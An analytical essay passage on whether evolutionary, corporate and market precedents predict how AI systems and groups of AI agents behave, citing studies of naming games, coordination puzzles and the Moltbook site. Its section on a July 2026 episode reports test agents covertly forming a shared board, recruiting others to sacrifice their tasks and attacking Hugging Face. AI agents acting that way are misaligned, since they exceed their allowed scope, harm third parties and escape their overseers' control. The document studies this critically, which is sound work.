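In the example of AI systems that were hard to remove, firms decided once a year whether to keep a system, and the entangled kind took 15 years to grow from half of the systems in use to 95%. A regulator could notice a change that slow and respond, but AI systems can act much faster than firms that decide once a year. Developers can also copy them exactly, and some of them can reason about the larger system they belong to. Each of these differences could make the precedents misleading, so that AI looks either more dangerous or safer than it is.

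### Speed

Institutions and evolution are slow because institutions act through meetings and evolution acts through generations. In October 1962, for example, American officials spent days arguing about whose pilot should fly over Cuba. A rare trait with a 10% advantage takes 121 generations to become nearly universal, or about 3,000 years in humans. If suppliers released a new version of an AI tool every month and favoured the better design to the same degree, the same change would take ten years, and among programs that copied themselves every minute it would take about two hours.

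Danzig warned that checks on machines will not have the centuries to develop that checks on markets and bureaucracies had. He thinks regulation is slow because people must first agree on a rule, and they usually agree only after something has gone wrong. He also suggests supervising AI systems more like junior officials than ordinary machines. Engineers test most machines before use and then rely on them, but managers keep reviewing officials and give them more responsibility in stages.

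The stock market crash of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, is an example of a failure at machine speed. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

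| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts while prices fall rapidly |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but increase their own holdings by only about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
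| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices stabilise and then recover |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling, in a market that is now rising |

The program's rule was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. As *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains, its own sales raised the volume of trading, so it sold faster. Suppose other trading comes to $V$ contracts a minute, and every contract the program sells changes hands $k$ times, including the first sale. The program's sales per minute then settle at

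$$S = \frac{0.09\,V}{1 - 0.09k}.$$

If $V$ is 10,000 and each contract the program sells changes hands once, it sells 989 contracts a minute. If each changes hands ten times, as fast traders pass it around, the program's sales rise to 9,000 a minute. If each changes hands twelve times, its sales keep growing until it has nothing left to sell. The same company had earlier used people as well as programs to sell as many contracts, and took more than five hours.

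*The Flash Crash*, a study based on records of E-Mini trades, concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash, although many people blamed them. It found that they behaved on 6 May as they had on the previous three days. But a trading rule that is harmless on an ordinary day can still make a crash worse. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the big sale or without the fast traders, so how much each contributed remains uncertain.

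The five-second pause seems to have worked. SEC (2010) slides from the preliminary inquiry date the rebound from the pause, which no official had to order. But the pause stopped only the fall in futures. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a second crisis, in individual shares, began at 2:45. Some shares traded for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

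Regulators introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Those halts required a fall of at least 10%, so they were not triggered on 6 May 2010. Regulators then added pauses for individual shares. This fits Danzig's view that controls follow failures.

People will therefore have less time to respond than the history of slow institutions suggests. Controls can be as fast as the machines, but somebody has to build them in advance and specify what should trigger them. This is easy for a sudden fall in price but much harder for a purchasing tool that slowly becomes impossible to remove, although a slow failure at least leaves time for debate.

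### How much selection can preserve

Copying matters because selection can preserve a useful design only if copies are accurate enough. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit, called the error threshold, in 1971. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) uses a simple version. Each organism carries a sequence of $L$ units, leaves $\sigma$ offspring and disappears. Each unit has a probability $p$ of going wrong in copying, and any error is fatal. An offspring is then correct with probability $(1-p)^L$, and the population lasts only if each organism leaves more than one correct copy on average:

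$$\sigma(1-p)^L > 1, \quad\text{or approximately}\quad L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{p}.$$

In Eigen's own model the faulty copies survive and compete. The formula is the same, but $\sigma$ is how many times faster the original reproduces than the faulty copies. If $\sigma$ is 2, selection can maintain a sequence of about 69 units at an error rate of 1%, and about 693,000 at an error rate of one in a million. The maximum length depends far more on copying accuracy than on $\sigma$. To maintain a sequence 100 times as long at the same error rate, $\sigma$ would have to rise from 2 to $2^{100}$.

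The formula is a rough guide because it applies only when one sequence is better than all the others and the others are equally bad (*Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*, 2017). In living things, many errors make no difference. One example is the hairpin ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. Selection could preserve its exact sequence only at error rates up to 4.2%, but its folded shape at up to 14.4% (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, 2014).

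### Whether firms evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues that firms do not evolve the way living things do, mainly because they are copied poorly. Firms compete and sometimes go bankrupt, but a new firm resembles its parent only loosely. Much of a firm's character comes from its senior managers, who cannot be copied when it founds a subsidiary. If half of any resemblance is lost in each generation, only about 6% remains after four, so most of what selection achieved earlier is gone. DNA copying makes only about one error per hundred million units in each generation, so a useful change can spread to the whole population and later changes can build on it.

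Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but he thinks it explains little about the ones that remain. If seven out of eight firms fail, a firm's survival provides three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. A complicated production system takes thousands of bits to describe, and he attributes nearly all of them to the people who designed it.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a firm's routines, such as how it hires staff or sets prices, play the part of genes. Routines outlast the people who follow them, and they spread when profitable firms expand. When a restaurant chain opens a new branch, it copies a working one, so its methods can spread without anyone founding a new firm.

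Readers of Yudkowsky's essay similarly objected that firms imitate one another's successes. Another reader answered that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, even though W. Edwards Deming and others promoted it from the 1930s to the 1980s.

Suppose a routine doubles the rate at which a chain opens branches, but each detail of it has a 5% chance of going wrong at each new branch. If every detail matters, the error threshold is about 14 details, and selection alone cannot maintain a longer routine. Real chains maintain much longer ones because managers inspect branches and correct mistakes. Those managers know what the routine is for, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that human intelligence contributes more than selection does. Nelson and Winter need only the weaker claim that simple routines last long enough for profitable ones to become common, which seems right.

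Selection can also have large effects without building anything complicated. One reader imagined tiny machines that copy themselves until a circuit stops them. If one machine loses that circuit and its copies lack it too, they could take over in one step of selection.

### Exact copies

An AI model is a file, and computers can detect and correct errors when they copy files, so the millionth copy is normally identical to the first. The error threshold therefore does not limit in practice how complicated a design can be. But there can be no selection among identical copies.

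Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying, molecule-sized machines so that changing one digit would scramble the whole set. He points out that the machines could then multiply enormously and hardly evolve at all.

AI models still vary, because developers release new versions and users give them different instructions. Most of this variation is deliberate, as it is in firms, but AI models can be copied far more accurately. If one version of a purchasing tool learns to bluff suppliers, its developers can install the ability in every shop that uses the tool. Selection among AI systems therefore need not be weak, even if poor copying weakens it among firms. AI tools are also less likely than the programs in Tierra to become parasites through random copying errors, because most of their variation is deliberate.

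### Failures that copies share

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Unlike computers running the same software, employees differ too much for one instruction to disable millions of them at once.

Shared errors can do damage even when no single error is serious. Suppose 1,000 retailers of equal size each forecast their sales with a typical error of 10%. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two retailers' errors, the typical error in the forecast for all $n$ of them together is

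$$10\%\times\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If the retailers' errors are independent, the error in their combined orders is only 0.3%, because some order too much while others order too little. If they all use the same tool and it makes the same mistake for each, the combined error is 10%, and their suppliers face a shortage or a glut. With a correlation of just 0.25 between the retailers' errors, the combined error is still 5%.

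Buying AI models from different developers may help less than expected. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of test questions.

Copying also makes some kinds of control easier. Carl Shulman discusses emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of human minds. Every copy of an emulation would start with the same motives and loyalties, so an employer could test some copies exhaustively and learn much more about the rest than testing one human employee reveals about another. Copies might change as their experiences diverged, so he suggests that they could agree to be deleted after a limited time. Developers who find a fault in one copy of an AI model can correct it in every copy, but any fault their tests miss is also in every copy.

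Members of evolved populations and human institutions differ from one another more than copies of an AI do, so these precedents overstate how well a large population of AI copies would withstand a single fault. They may also overstate how hard the fault would be to correct once someone has found it.

### Institutions made for people

Copying also raises the question of what counts as a member of an institution. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that familiar markets and firms suit people because people have private minds, learn skills instead of copying them, and remain one person throughout their lives. In a contract with a plumber, the same person has the skill, does the work, bears the responsibility and receives the money. With AI, each of these could belong to a different party.

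In one simulated market, 16 planning programs and 16 exact copies of them handled 64 route-planning tasks for eight customers. Only four tasks could run at a time, because copying a program doesn't add computing power. The simulation ran under each of three sets of rules.

| Status of a copy | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| New independent supplier | The copy | The copy | 40 |
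| Extra capacity that the original owner licenses out | A temporary program with no account | The original owner | 24, plus 64 temporary programs |
| Successor to the original | The original and its copies jointly | Whichever of them does the work | 40 |

The programs found the same routes in the same time in all three cases. Only the ownership, duties and payments differed, so an observer can't tell from the programs' behavior whether a market has many suppliers or a few large ones. Every task succeeded, so the simulation doesn't show how well the rules would work when tasks fail. Joint responsibility would probably help little among exact copies, because they would usually fail at the same tasks.

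Gurney and Morstatter conclude that human history offers only one sample of the abilities an institution's members can have. They allow that a search for institutions that suit AI might keep finding the familiar ones, which would suggest that firms and markets work for reasons beyond human limitations. Until somebody carries out that search, results about firms that don't depend on who can copy whom, such as the voting paradox, are more likely to apply to AI.

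### Whether corporations are superintelligent

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that a large corporation is not a superintelligence. If it were, centuries of experience with corporations would tell us a good deal about very capable AI. He grants that a corporation far exceeds any individual at work it can divide. No single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as the company's. But many problems don't divide like this. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have hired a very strong Go player, but it would not have played much better than that player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

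Suppose the quality of people's ideas for solving a problem follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best idea from 100 people will score about 138 on average, and the best from 1,000 people about 149. A company that hires 900 more people therefore gains only about 11 points, and it still has to recognise the best idea.

Extra people also do little for work that has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project consists of such work and the rest divides perfectly, 1,000 people finish it only

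$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/1000} \approx 9.9$$

times as fast as one person. If each worker were ten times faster, the whole project would be 99 times as fast. Corporations can't do this, because their workers think at human speed, but a system of AI tools might.

Yudkowsky adds that corporations often miss strategies an outsider can see, and are frequently less clever than their chief executives. They also do little to improve how they think; very few, for example, use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be late.

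His critics think he underrates organisations. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on an internet forum, argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than any human and work hard to become smarter, for instance by hiring analysts and buying analytical software. Another post, *The UFAI among us*, describes corporations as AI systems made of people, and asks whether such a system would be any less likely to develop values that differ from its members'. But it concedes that corporations are poor designs for an AI, because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly.

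This dispute is partly about the word "superintelligent", since both sides agree that corporations can do things no individual can. Yudkowsky seems to be right about problems that can't be divided among many people. In 2016 a single program, AlphaGo, beat one of the world's best Go players, which no committee of weaker players had looked likely to do. However, the critics' point about values doesn't depend on how intelligent corporations are, because a corporation no cleverer than its best manager can still pursue something its members would not choose.

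Many of the limits on corporations are limits on people, who think slowly, can't merge their minds and have to explain things to one another in words. Judging by corporations would therefore underestimate how capable a system of AI parts could become. Yudkowsky warns that societies' survival alongside corporations doesn't show that superintelligent AI would be safe, and that the harm corporations do doesn't show that concern about AI is a distraction from it.

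### Parts that understand the whole

AI components can now do a good deal without help. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. These are mostly software tasks, and a success rate of one half is low for unsupervised work. A chain of ten such tasks, with nobody correcting mistakes, would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Still, to complete a 16-hour task, a component has to keep track of an aim and change its approach when something fails, which a cell or a random trading program cannot do.

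Such a component can also represent the aim of the system it belongs to. Suppose the retailer replaces its purchasing tool with a language model that reads the firm's business plan. If the owners freeze the advertising budget, the model might infer that the firm still wants to grow, and offer customers discounts instead. The firm would then find a new way to grow, as an agent would, without a long process of selection. Evolution and the random traders are too reassuring as precedents, because they suggest that simple parts stay simple unless selection changes them. The bank employees who opened accounts without customers' permission are a closer precedent, since they understood their target and invented ways to reach it.

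A component that understands the whole system can also notice when the system is doing harm. For example, a language model that handles a firm's purchasing could tell the owners that the firm is ordering goods nobody wants. Developers could give one component the job of watching for harm and let it stop the others. A body has no part that can understand what the body is doing and object to it, so a dog's liver cell can't warn anyone that the dog is about to bite a child. Evolution is therefore too alarming a precedent for AI in this respect.

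Organisations do have such parts, and their members' separate interests also restrain what the organisation does. Arbital points out that a manager may decline to break the law for the company because she would go to prison while most of the profit would go to others. Copies of one AI model may have no such difference of interest, so they would tend to refuse or comply together unless their instructions or information differed.

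## Do groups of AI systems behave as the precedents suggest?

Researchers now run language models in groups of tens, hundreds and sometimes thousands, and can check whether the groups behave as evolution, organisations and markets would suggest. Four predictions are specific enough that the results could prove them wrong.

1. Groups will form conventions that nobody gave to any member.
2. Roles and a division of labour will appear without anyone assigning them.
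3. A group will show biases or aims that its members lack, as List and Pettit's committees can.
4. Groups of fixed tools that don't respond to one another will show none of this. This goes further than the theorem about fixed policies, which denies only that such a group is an agent.

### A naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested the prediction about conventions with a game. At each step, a program picked two agents at random from a population of 24 and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions and was told to maximise its own points. The instructions didn't mention a population, so no agent had a reason to seek agreement with anyone but its current partner.

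The researchers ran separate populations for each of four models: three versions of Meta's Llama, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model's populations settled on a single letter, and all but the oldest model's did so by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. So did populations that could choose from the whole alphabet, but this is less impressive, because they always chose A, which nearly every agent preferred from the start.

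They then tested how stable a convention was by adding agents that always gave a different letter. In similar experiments with people, such a committed minority could overturn a convention once it made up about 25% of the group. Among language models, the threshold ranged from 2% (a single agent in a population of 48) to 67%. The threshold depended on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. One model's populations abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents.

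Influence seems less evenly shared in populations that mix models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that the stronger model's convention took over in naming games with models from seven families. The paper's explanation is that all the models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the models' training data may have included descriptions of the naming game, and that the models may be reproducing its known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Ashery and colleagues, 2025) answers that recognising a game doesn't prove a model is relying on its training data about it, and that the favoured letters differ from model to model. Both sides may be partly right. Training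 on descriptions of the game could explain why the agents try to match each other, but it can't explain which of ten arbitrary letters 24 agents settle on.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) largely avoids the objection with a different kind of experiment, in which neural networks develop a language by communicating about photographs. Without imitation, the networks understood each other 98.6% of the time but scored only 68% on a measure of how far they used the same words. When they also imitated one another a little, that score rose to 83%, and understanding fell slightly, to 97.4%. Populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 seemed to reach the same levels, though the larger ones took longer. So agents can form conventions without having read about human ones, though they don't need a fully shared language to communicate well.

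### Biases that appear in company

The naming game also provides the best-known evidence that a group can have a bias its members lack. Agents choosing between Q and M showed no significant preference on their first move, but their populations settled on one letter more often than the other.

Ashery and colleagues traced this to how a model responds to its record of past interactions. After a match, agents nearly always repeated the winning letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched to their partner's. This rule alone would never produce agreement, because when an agent that says Q meets one that says M, both switch, and the population has as many of each as before. Agreement has to come from agents that depart from the rule because of earlier interactions in their record.

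One version of Llama favored M over Q. An agent that had chosen M, failed, switched to Q and failed again went back to M 85% of the time. When an agent had started with Q and failed with both, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely records of two interactions, the chance of choosing M was 56%. Each agent that chose M made M more common in other agents' records, so this small preference grew until every agent chose M.

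The members arguably had this bias individually. Each favoured M when its record was mixed, and showing a single model enough invented records could have revealed this without running a population. The experiment still shows that testing agents one at a time, with no history, can miss a bias that decides what the group does.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a similar effect when the bias is there from the start. The researchers gave the debating models an adjustable push toward one answer. When the models' outputs were not very random, a strong enough push made the whole group align sharply instead of gradually shifting its average view. Interaction amplified this bias but did not create it. Neither study found a group with an aim of its own, since a preference for M over Q doesn't lead a population to do anything else to bring M about.

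### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for a division of labour. In his game, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's proposals, don't know how many agents there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten behave identically, they can reach only multiples of ten, so they can't hit a target of 237. To reach it, some have to change their numbers while others keep theirs the same.

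Riedl wanted to know whether the group carried information that no single agent did. One of his measures is

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s contribution. $I(A;B)$ is the mutual information between $A$ and $B$, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. A positive $S$ means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions do, even when one adds up what each of them reveals.

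For example, suppose two fair coins are rigged to match on each toss if they matched on the last one, and to differ otherwise. By looking at both coins, we can predict whether they will match next time, which is one bit of information, but looking at only one coin doesn't help us predict this. $S$ is therefore 1. If the coins are instead exact copies that always repeat the same face, and $V$ is that face, we can get the whole bit from either coin, so $S$ is $1 - 2 = -1$. The measure can therefore miss coordination when members duplicate one another.

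Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to "think about what other agents might do".

The pooled results showed information at the group level under all three sets of instructions. But this finding depends heavily on the pooling, because only about 3.5% of the groups showed it significantly on their own, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The differences between the instructions are more informative. With only the game's rules, agents differed mainly through random drift. Personas gave them stable differences. The guesses of three agents together provided reliable information about the group's next error only when the agents also had to think about the others. Riedl takes this as a sign that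 the group was pursuing the goal as a unit.

The prediction was that roles would appear without anyone assigning them, but they were clearest when Riedl gave the agents different characters and told them to consider each other. Even then, the groups did not solve the puzzle significantly more often. Larger models from other developers gave broadly similar results, while a small version of Llama mostly kept oscillating. Riedl used only one task and warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from the results.

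*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that collective behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries this kind of joint information. This test would make claims of emergence easier to check, but a high score shows only that the members are linked, since the rigged coins also pass and have no goals.

### A market and a social network

The agents in these games had narrow tasks and few choices. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The agents search, ask questions, negotiate and pay, and the researchers measure how much customers gain. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All of them strongly favoured the first offer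 they received, which made speed 10 to 30 times as important as quality.

In such a market, businesses that reply quickly would drive out those that offer better value, although no customer wants this. That is a clear goal-like effect at the market level. But it comes from a bias that every shopping agent has, so it doesn't support the prediction about biases that members lack.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed to offer an unscripted test of how AI agents behave in groups. By 2 February it had reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, and its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cautions that the site did little to check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person, and that no one can tell from public records what the agents did on their own initiative and what their owners prompted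 them to do.

Some people clearly steered events on Moltbook. Agents left to themselves post on a regular schedule, which a human prompt disrupts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used this pattern to look for human involvement, and found that none of the viral episodes it traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

Interaction between AI agents on the social network Moltbook only partly resembled interaction between people. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the volume of interaction grew with the number of members much as it does on human networks, but agents far more often formed groups of three in which every member was in contact with the other two. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that exchanges were fast but shallow, with much duplicated text, and suggests that the site may be a "thin simulacrum"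 of human behaviour online.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for leaders on Moltbook and found that the most influential accounts changed rapidly. When asked who was influential, agents disagreed and often named accounts or posts that did not exist. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of shared memory. Agents in the naming game had a record of past encounters and earned points for matching. Moltbook's agents interacted a great deal but had no comparable reward for agreeing.

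### A message board in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them came to share a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied how the agents had organised themselves. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a division of labour that no person had set up. One agent inherited a file of work from the agent that had started the board, and began handing out tasks. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated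 work to others. Some agents acted as recruiters, persuading agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Agents wrote words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work, but coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

This episode is much better evidence for roles than Riedl's game, because nobody asked the agents to cooperate. It also supports the prediction about conventions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) repeated the beginning of the episode under controlled conditions. Agents that could not finish their task again began to coordinate when they had a shared board.

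But according to OpenAI's account, mentioned in Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, agents had been using such boards in training since May, a period the investigators did not examine. Training may therefore have already reinforced some of the habits the agents showed in July. Most of the activity also came from a single internal model, so the agents had much the same dispositions from the start.

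Agents can organise in this way without intending to. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), which reconstructs an episode on a public wiki, finds that agents usually first used the wiki as an external memory rather than to communicate. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) compares two such episodes to how strangers improvise after a disaster. It stresses that a message board is only a place to leave messages, and describes the agents themselves as a social network, with identities, norms and work done to the individual's detriment.

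### Was the group an agent?

*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) goes further and argues that a higher-level entity did emerge, which Grinbaum calls the Board to distinguish it from the software. He points out that its projects and conventions outlasted particular agents, that it contained different roles, and that no one had deliberately created it. Most importantly, its members treated its demands as reasons to act. One agent hesitated over a promise to risk its own task and wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". It agreed to go ahead after another agent reminded it of its commitment. Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence, meaning that the agents produced a social order together and then treated it as if it came from outside.

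The title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which 200 angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum found no such oath among the agents. He thinks people will tell the agents' story as if there had been one, because a founding act is easier to follow than thousands of small exchanges. Within days, newspapers were writing about a "swarm" and a "hive mind".

The Board had changing members and no unified procedure for making decisions, and he doesn't claim that it meets the conditions philosophers set for a group agent. He treats an agent's written reasoning as a record of the reasons it gave, not as proof of what caused its behaviour. AI systems helped select the exchanges that the investigators quote, and he leaves open how representative those exchanges are.

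The Board's persistence is harder to judge than he suggests. Activity in the attack fell sharply once many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators identified. The investigators attribute the fall partly to these runs ending and partly to a lack of useful results. If losing the coordinators was enough to stop the work, the organisation depended on them more than Apple depended on Steve Jobs.

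It is also unclear whether the group had an aim of its own. Many agents had been given impossible tasks, and each was trying to get a passing score from the same automatic scorer, so working together served an aim they already had. The best evidence for a separate group aim is that some agents gave up their own chances of passing, putting the group's interest ahead of their assigned task. Showing that the group as a whole was an agent would require an experiment that no one has done. Researchers would have to change what the scorer rewarded, or remove a coordinator, and check whether a model with a single decision-maker predicted what happened next.

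### Tools that don't respond

All these groups consist of trained agents, nearly all of which learned from human text. Grinbaum notes that the agents got words such as "veto", "owner" and "commitment" from that text, although they had never before belonged to a group that used them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that develop norms about punishing those who fail to punish rule-breakers, and others that give in to what looks like peer pressure. People have long written about both. So the experiments can show how readily such agents organise, but they provide little evidence about whether a group of pure tools would.

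The committed agents in the naming game are the nearest thing to fixed tools, because they always gave the same letter whatever the others did. If 12 of 24 agents always gave Q and the other 12 always gave M, a random pair would match 11 times in 23, or 48% of the time, however long the game ran, so no convention could form.

Agents that follow fixed rules can still form a convention. In the simplest mathematical version of the naming game, each agent keeps a list of names. A listener that hears an unfamiliar name adds it to its list. If the name is already on the list, both agents delete every other name. This rule never changes and takes no intelligence to follow, but it changes the agents' lists, and large populations reliably settle on one name.

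A language model's parameters don't change while it plays the game either, but *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* says language models can adapt in a limited way, because they adjust their answers to the conversation so far. Conventions could therefore develop even if a supplier froze every tool in the retailer's firm, as long as the tools kept records of their dealings and responded to those records. The prediction holds only for tools that neither remember nor respond to one another.

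### Designing institutions for AI agents

If arrangement matters as much as these cases suggest, people could choose the arrangement instead of waiting for one to emerge. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) turned seven historical governments into ways of organising AI agents. In their version of Tang China, for example, one agent reviews a plan and can send it back before six others carry it out. In their version of Edo Japan, four agents work independently and another collects the results. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on one set of tests.

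| Organisation | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Mongol Empire (a chain of specialists) | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China (review before action) | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Edo Japan (independent domains) | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |

No institution was best for every model, and review greatly improved one model's results but made another's much worse. Fei and colleagues suggest that when a model can't satisfy its reviewer, repeated rejections can use up the available steps. The institutions also differ in the number of agents and their instructions, so structure alone may not explain the differences in results.

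In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes seven principles, drawn largely from research on how people share resources and check one another's claims. One is that agents should judge independently. In a scientific journal for AI agents, this would mean choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each review before the reviewers see the others. Another is that access to shared benefits should depend on contributing. Operators would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers, which would discourage a flood of unreviewed submissions. Törnberg also wants people to keep control over the purpose of a group of agents.

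Törnberg has built a journal, MoltJournal, around five of the principles, but he warns that what works for people may fail for agents. Someone can copy or replace an agent that has a bad reputation, so losing a reputation is less of a threat, and an operator can earn credits with superficial reviews. He therefore proposes giving matched populations of agents different rules and comparing what they produce. Such experiments could also test the four predictions more directly than most current evidence does.

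| Prediction | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Groups form conventions no member was given | Ashery and colleagues found them in every model they tried, and agents used shared signals on the July 2026 board. Moltbook's agents reached no consensus on who was influential | Strong where agents remember and gain by agreeing, weak elsewhere |
| Roles and division of labour appear | The July 2026 agents had coordinators and recruiters. Riedl found stable roles mainly after assigning personas | Moderate, resting largely on one episode |
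| The group shows biases or aims its members lack | Populations favoured a letter that agents did not favour on their first move. The July 2026 agents mostly shared an aim they already had | Moderate for biases, weak for aims |
| Groups of fixed, unresponsive tools show none of this | Agents that never change their answer can't converge, but fixed rules with a memory can produce conventions | Supported by reasoning for tools without memory or response, and hardly tested |
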